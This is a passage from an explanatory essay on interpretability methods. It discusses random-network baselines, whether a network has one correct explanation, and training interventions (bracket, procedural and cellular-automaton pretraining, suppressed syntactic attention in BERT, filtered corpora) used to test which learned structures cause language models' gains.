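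It also matters which weights the researchers randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether training made any difference. For places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which tests whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. The vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers.

The test catches findings that come from the input or from a method flexible enough to succeed on anything. With the nonlinear maps for Pythia, for example, if every random network reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even a perfect score for the trained model has a *p* of 1.

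The paper acknowledges that the test is easy to pass. A small *p* shows that the trained network scores higher than random ones, but not why. A probe can pass by detecting a property that the network learned for another task and doesn't use for this one. The map from gender to verb number would probably pass too, since it relies on a direction for verb number that the model learned in training. Several competing explanations can also pass, because the test compares each one only with random networks, not with the other explanations.

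### Does there have to be one right explanation?

On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let us predict and control a network well enough for some purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. A pragmatist could treat the many explanations of the XOR network in the same way.

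Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. They need identifiability because, if several algorithms fit equally well, the evidence gives them no reason to believe their favourite is the real one.

Pragmatists can't ignore the problem either. In the OR-gate network, an engineer who thinks the circuit uses only A will predict every ordinary output correctly. But if they delete A to stop the behaviour, B will still produce it. Joshi and colleagues make this point against purely pragmatic research. Success on a test task is a guide to success elsewhere only if researchers have ruled out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that worked on familiar data and failed when the data changed.

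The difficulty for realists is that researchers already know every weight, so nothing about the computation is hidden at the level of single units. The open question is whether one simplified description of the computation is uniquely right. No standard that treats pathways A and B alike could favour the A-only circuit over the B-only one, and the network in fact has both pathways.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards the pragmatic view and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one. Realists have reason to do the same, because the explanations may agree on what matters. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a step that tracks whether the head noun is singular or plural, researchers have good evidence for that step even if they can't tell how the network carries it out. The strength of that evidence depends on how complete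 their list of candidates is, since an explanation that nobody considered might not include the step.

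## Intervening on training to test whether a learned structure causes the gain

Researchers can show that a network's answers depend on a structure without knowing whether learning that structure raised its score. A network that never learned it might have found another method and scored just as well.

Tests on a finished network can overstate or understate a structure's role. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that a network may learn a behavior early in training and keep it after it is no longer needed. If other parts of the network now cancel out the behavior's effects, removing it does damage and makes it look essential. The paper also cites a study in which neurons that respond to a single class of input were needed only early in training, so ablating them later would understate their role.

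To test whether a learned structure causes the gain in score, researchers have to change the training itself. They can teach the network the structure in advance or prevent it from learning the structure.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, taught structure in advance. They trained language models briefly on an artificial language and then on ordinary web text, which the models learned starting from the weights they already had. They compared four languages:

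| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | Every bracket that opens must close |
| Nested brackets | ([{}]) | Each closing bracket matches the most recent open one |
| Crossing brackets | ([{])} | Every bracket must close, but in any order |
| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

Hu and colleagues expected that the best language to train on first would link distant symbols hierarchically, as grammar does, and that transformers could learn it well enough to handle longer strings than they trained on. Crossing brackets meet both conditions by the theoretical criteria the team used, and they helped most. A model with a billion parameters normally reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets first, it needed 1.10 billion in total, 33% fewer.

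Since the rest of the training was the same, the bracket stage caused the saving. Hu and colleagues used a smaller model to test whether any first stage would have helped. Starting with extra web text helped less than starting with nested or crossing brackets. Starting with random strings made the model worse than having no first stage, whereas swapped reasoning traces had succeeded with mazes.

Another possibility is that the model only learned which symbols tend to occur together. To test this, the researchers generated strings that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in the crossing-bracket language but ignored its rule. All three kinds helped less than the real language. Of the three, strings that matched triples helped most and strings that matched single symbols helped least, so short patterns may explain part of the gain, but not all.

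The grammar results fit the hierarchical explanation less well. All four languages made the model better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, including the copying language, which has no hierarchy and did not help the model predict web text. Better grammar scores after training on brackets are therefore weak evidence that the model learned about hierarchy.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the bracket mechanism inside the trained model. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the text stage, they kept only these heads and replaced the outputs of the others with their means. The model did better on text with these heads than with a random half or with the other half.

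This is good evidence that the model reused those heads, but not that they still do anything like matching brackets. They may simply have been the first heads to become useful, which could make them important for whatever the model learned next. Repeating the test on a model first trained on web text would help check this.

### Shuffled data, shuffled weights and sharper attention

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested more of the rival explanations. They first trained models on data from simple procedures, such as matching brackets, sorting a list or removing duplicates. After training on 2.1 million tokens of this data, a small language model needed only 55% as much web text to reach its usual loss on that text.

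They ran most of their controls on much smaller networks, with two layers and 16 activations per token. These networks then learned simple tasks, such as looking up one of 30 stored values. The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds.

| Task | No first stage | Procedural data first | Shuffled data first | Weights shuffled after first stage | Noise added to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
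| Looking up a value | 11% | 99% | 10% | 17% | 51% |
| Addition | 59% | 88% | 52% | 61% | 62% |
| Addition with digits reversed | 76% | 90% | 65% | 83% | 91% |
| Sorting | 83% | 99% | 70% | 94% | 72% |

(The shuffled data may be of a different kind from the data behind the other columns.)

Shuffling each training sequence keeps its symbols but destroys their order. With shuffled sequences, the gain disappeared on all four tasks, so neither the symbols nor the extra training can explain it.

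Shuffling the weights within each layer tests whether the first stage helped merely by giving them a better overall size. Shuffling removed more than 90% of the gain for looking up values and for ordinary addition, so size does not explain the gain on those tasks. For sorting, about 70% of the gain survived, and for reversed addition, the results varied too much between seeds to tell. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefits depend on the precise arrangement of the weights, but their results support this for only two of the four tasks.

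Adding noise is a weaker control because noise can lower accuracy by itself. With twice the noise used in the table, accuracy on sorting fell to 38%, far below that of networks with no first stage.

The first stage also produced some sharp attention heads, which concentrate on a few tokens. To test whether sharpness alone was enough to produce the gain, the researchers added a loss term that made three heads equally sharp in a network without a first stage. That network did much worse at looking up values than one that received three sharp heads from the first stage. So it matters which tokens the heads attend to, at least for this task.

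Finally, they carried over only some of the layers and reset the rest to random values. After a first stage of training on copying sequences, carrying over just the attention layers gave 99% accuracy at looking up values, compared with 19% when the whole network was carried over. The other layers had apparently learned something that interfered with the lookup task.

For natural language, the most useful layers to carry over were the ones that transform each token's activations separately. With only these layers carried over, the language model needed just 42% of the usual amount of text. Since the attention layers were less useful here, the test of sharp attention provides little evidence about why procedural data helps with language.

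### Cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, ran a similar control on language itself. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state at each step according to a rule that depends on their neighbours. Each training sequence had a different rule, set by a small network with random weights, so the model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

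They compared first stages of 164 million tokens in a model with 1.6 billion parameters, averaging four runs of each:

| First stage | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.66 |
| Web text from another collection | 14.69 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 |

The automata were not designed to contain nested phrases or any other grammatical structure, so a large gain on language does not require a first stage that imitates grammar. The comparison may be unfair to brackets, though, because Hu and colleagues had found that crossing brackets work better than nested ones. In their smaller model, nested brackets worked best at around 65 million tokens, and longer training on them was harmful.

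To test whether the automata just produced better starting weights, Lee and colleagues gave a 400-million-parameter model random weights with the same simple statistics as those of a model trained on automata. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for a model with no first stage of training and 16.32 for one first trained on automata. The statistics account for about 4% of the gain. This is stronger evidence against that explanation than the results from the tiny networks, because it comes from a language model.

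The two studies disagree about where the useful learning is stored. Lee and colleagues reset parts of the model after the first stage and found that resetting attention did the most harm, for both web text and code. Keeping the other main layers made the model worse on web text. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for language. Differences in the studies' data or models could explain the disagreement.

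None of these controls rules out the possibility that the first stage teaches a general skill, such as finding useful information earlier in the input. Random strings and shuffled sequences provide little training in this skill because their earlier tokens do little to help predict later ones. Lee and colleagues found some support for this explanation in induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After training on automata, models had 22 times as many heads with this attention pattern as untrained models.

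But this is only a correlation between the heads and the later gain. The failure of the copying language also suggests that learning to copy is not enough. A better test would be to stop induction heads from forming during the first stage and see whether the gain disappears.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues did such an experiment with a different kind of attention. In BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads appear suddenly during training, and soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the heads make the improvement possible, but something else could cause both.

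To find out, the researchers trained new copies of BERT with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for predicting words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs. Accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model scored the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give 50%.

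| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Accuracy, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Accuracy, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training removed about half of the model's above-chance accuracy by 300,000 steps, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because each of the two scores has a standard error of 5 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the suppressed model still did better than guessing, so it had learned other ways to get some sentences right. Promoting the attention made the loss much worse without clearly improving grammar.

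Briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the start of training helped slightly at first, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Longer suppression did lasting harm. At about 6,000 steps, the suppressed model began to learn an alternative strategy that seems to rely on more distant words. If the researchers lifted the suppression penalty well after that, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Results were worst when they lifted it while the model was changing strategy.

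A correlational study alone would have missed the effect. Chen and colleagues also examined 25 copies of BERT trained normally with different seeds. The copies whose attention matched grammatical links more closely were no better at grammar. Both results could hold if a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and all 25 copies had enough. This is consistent with the runs that promoted syntactic attention, in which grammar began to improve before the attention had stopped rising.

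The penalty may also have changed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together and help to predict each other, so the penalty would also hurt a model that uses nearby words without regard for grammar. A useful control would be to penalise attention between unlinked words at the same distances. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention, but point out that whenever they shifted the rise in this attention, grammar still improved after it.

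### Removing the sentences that teach a rule

Researchers can also change the training text instead of the network. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes filtered-corpus training, in which researchers remove every sentence of a certain kind, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the missing kind. For example, they could remove all sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and test whether the model still prefers "are" to "is" in such sentences.

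*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct from indirect evidence. The removed sentences are direct evidence for the rule, while sentences such as "The keys are on the table" are indirect evidence because the learner has to infer what happens when a phrase comes between subject and verb.

Jumelet found that filtering out direct examples had little effect on models' judgements of grammar, so the models mostly didn't need those examples for the constructions tested. This is evidence against the idea that models only repeat patterns they have seen in the same construction. It doesn't show which rule they learned instead, since the first-noun rule would also pass the test in our example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) investigates which sentences teach the rule, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training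 example affected a prediction.

An automatic filter can miss sentences, as happened when Ravichander and colleagues tried to keep only sentences in one tense. Filtering also leaves the model with less text and a different mix of words, so a fair comparison would remove the same number of random sentences from the other model's text.

### How many examples a rule needs

Researchers can also vary the number of examples of a rule instead of removing them all. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show that just comparing rules that are common in the training data with rules that are rare can mislead. They generated strings with finite automata in which each transition has a fixed probability. One automaton produces either a string of a's, which transformers learn easily, or a string with an odd number of b's, which is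 hard for them to learn.

If the second kind of string is rare and the model does badly on it, the model may have seen too few examples, or the rule may be hard to learn. Making these strings rarer also changes the average length of the training strings, which could affect learning too.

The researchers compared two ways to measure the effect of the number of examples, $N$:

- Correlational: choose many sets of probabilities at random, generate training data from each, and compare the models' performance with the $N$ that happens to result. This estimates $P(\text{performance} \mid N)$.
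- Causal: choose the probabilities in the same way, but force the data from each automaton to contain exactly $N$ examples. This estimates $P(\text{performance} \mid do(N))$.

In the correlational version, data with few examples come mostly from automata that rarely produce them, and those automata may be harder or easier to learn for other reasons. In the causal version, the number of examples does not depend on the automaton. The two methods gave different results in all three sets of experiments. In one, which used many automata with dozens of states, the correlational trend was the opposite of the causal one.

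The causal version still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of examples. For instance, if more b's make the strings longer, the measured effect includes the effect of length. Forcing an exact count is also far easier in an automaton than in ordinary text, where researchers may not agree on what counts as an example of a rule.

### Different networks, and larger ones

As with remove-and-retrain, this intervention produces a different network, so the score of Chen and colleagues' suppressed BERT doesn't show how much an ordinary trained BERT relies on syntactic attention. To measure that, researchers also need to intervene on the ordinary model's activations.

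Small models may also be a poor guide to large ones. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the saving in web text was 45% for a model with 124 million parameters and 34% for one with 1.3 billion. Lee and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Their improvement in perplexity on one collection was 4% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 6% for one with 3 billion. Both studies also gave the larger model more text, so neither trend can be attributed to size alone. The largest of these models trained on 98 billion tokens. Leading language models train on trillions, which could be enough for them to learn the same skills without a first stage.
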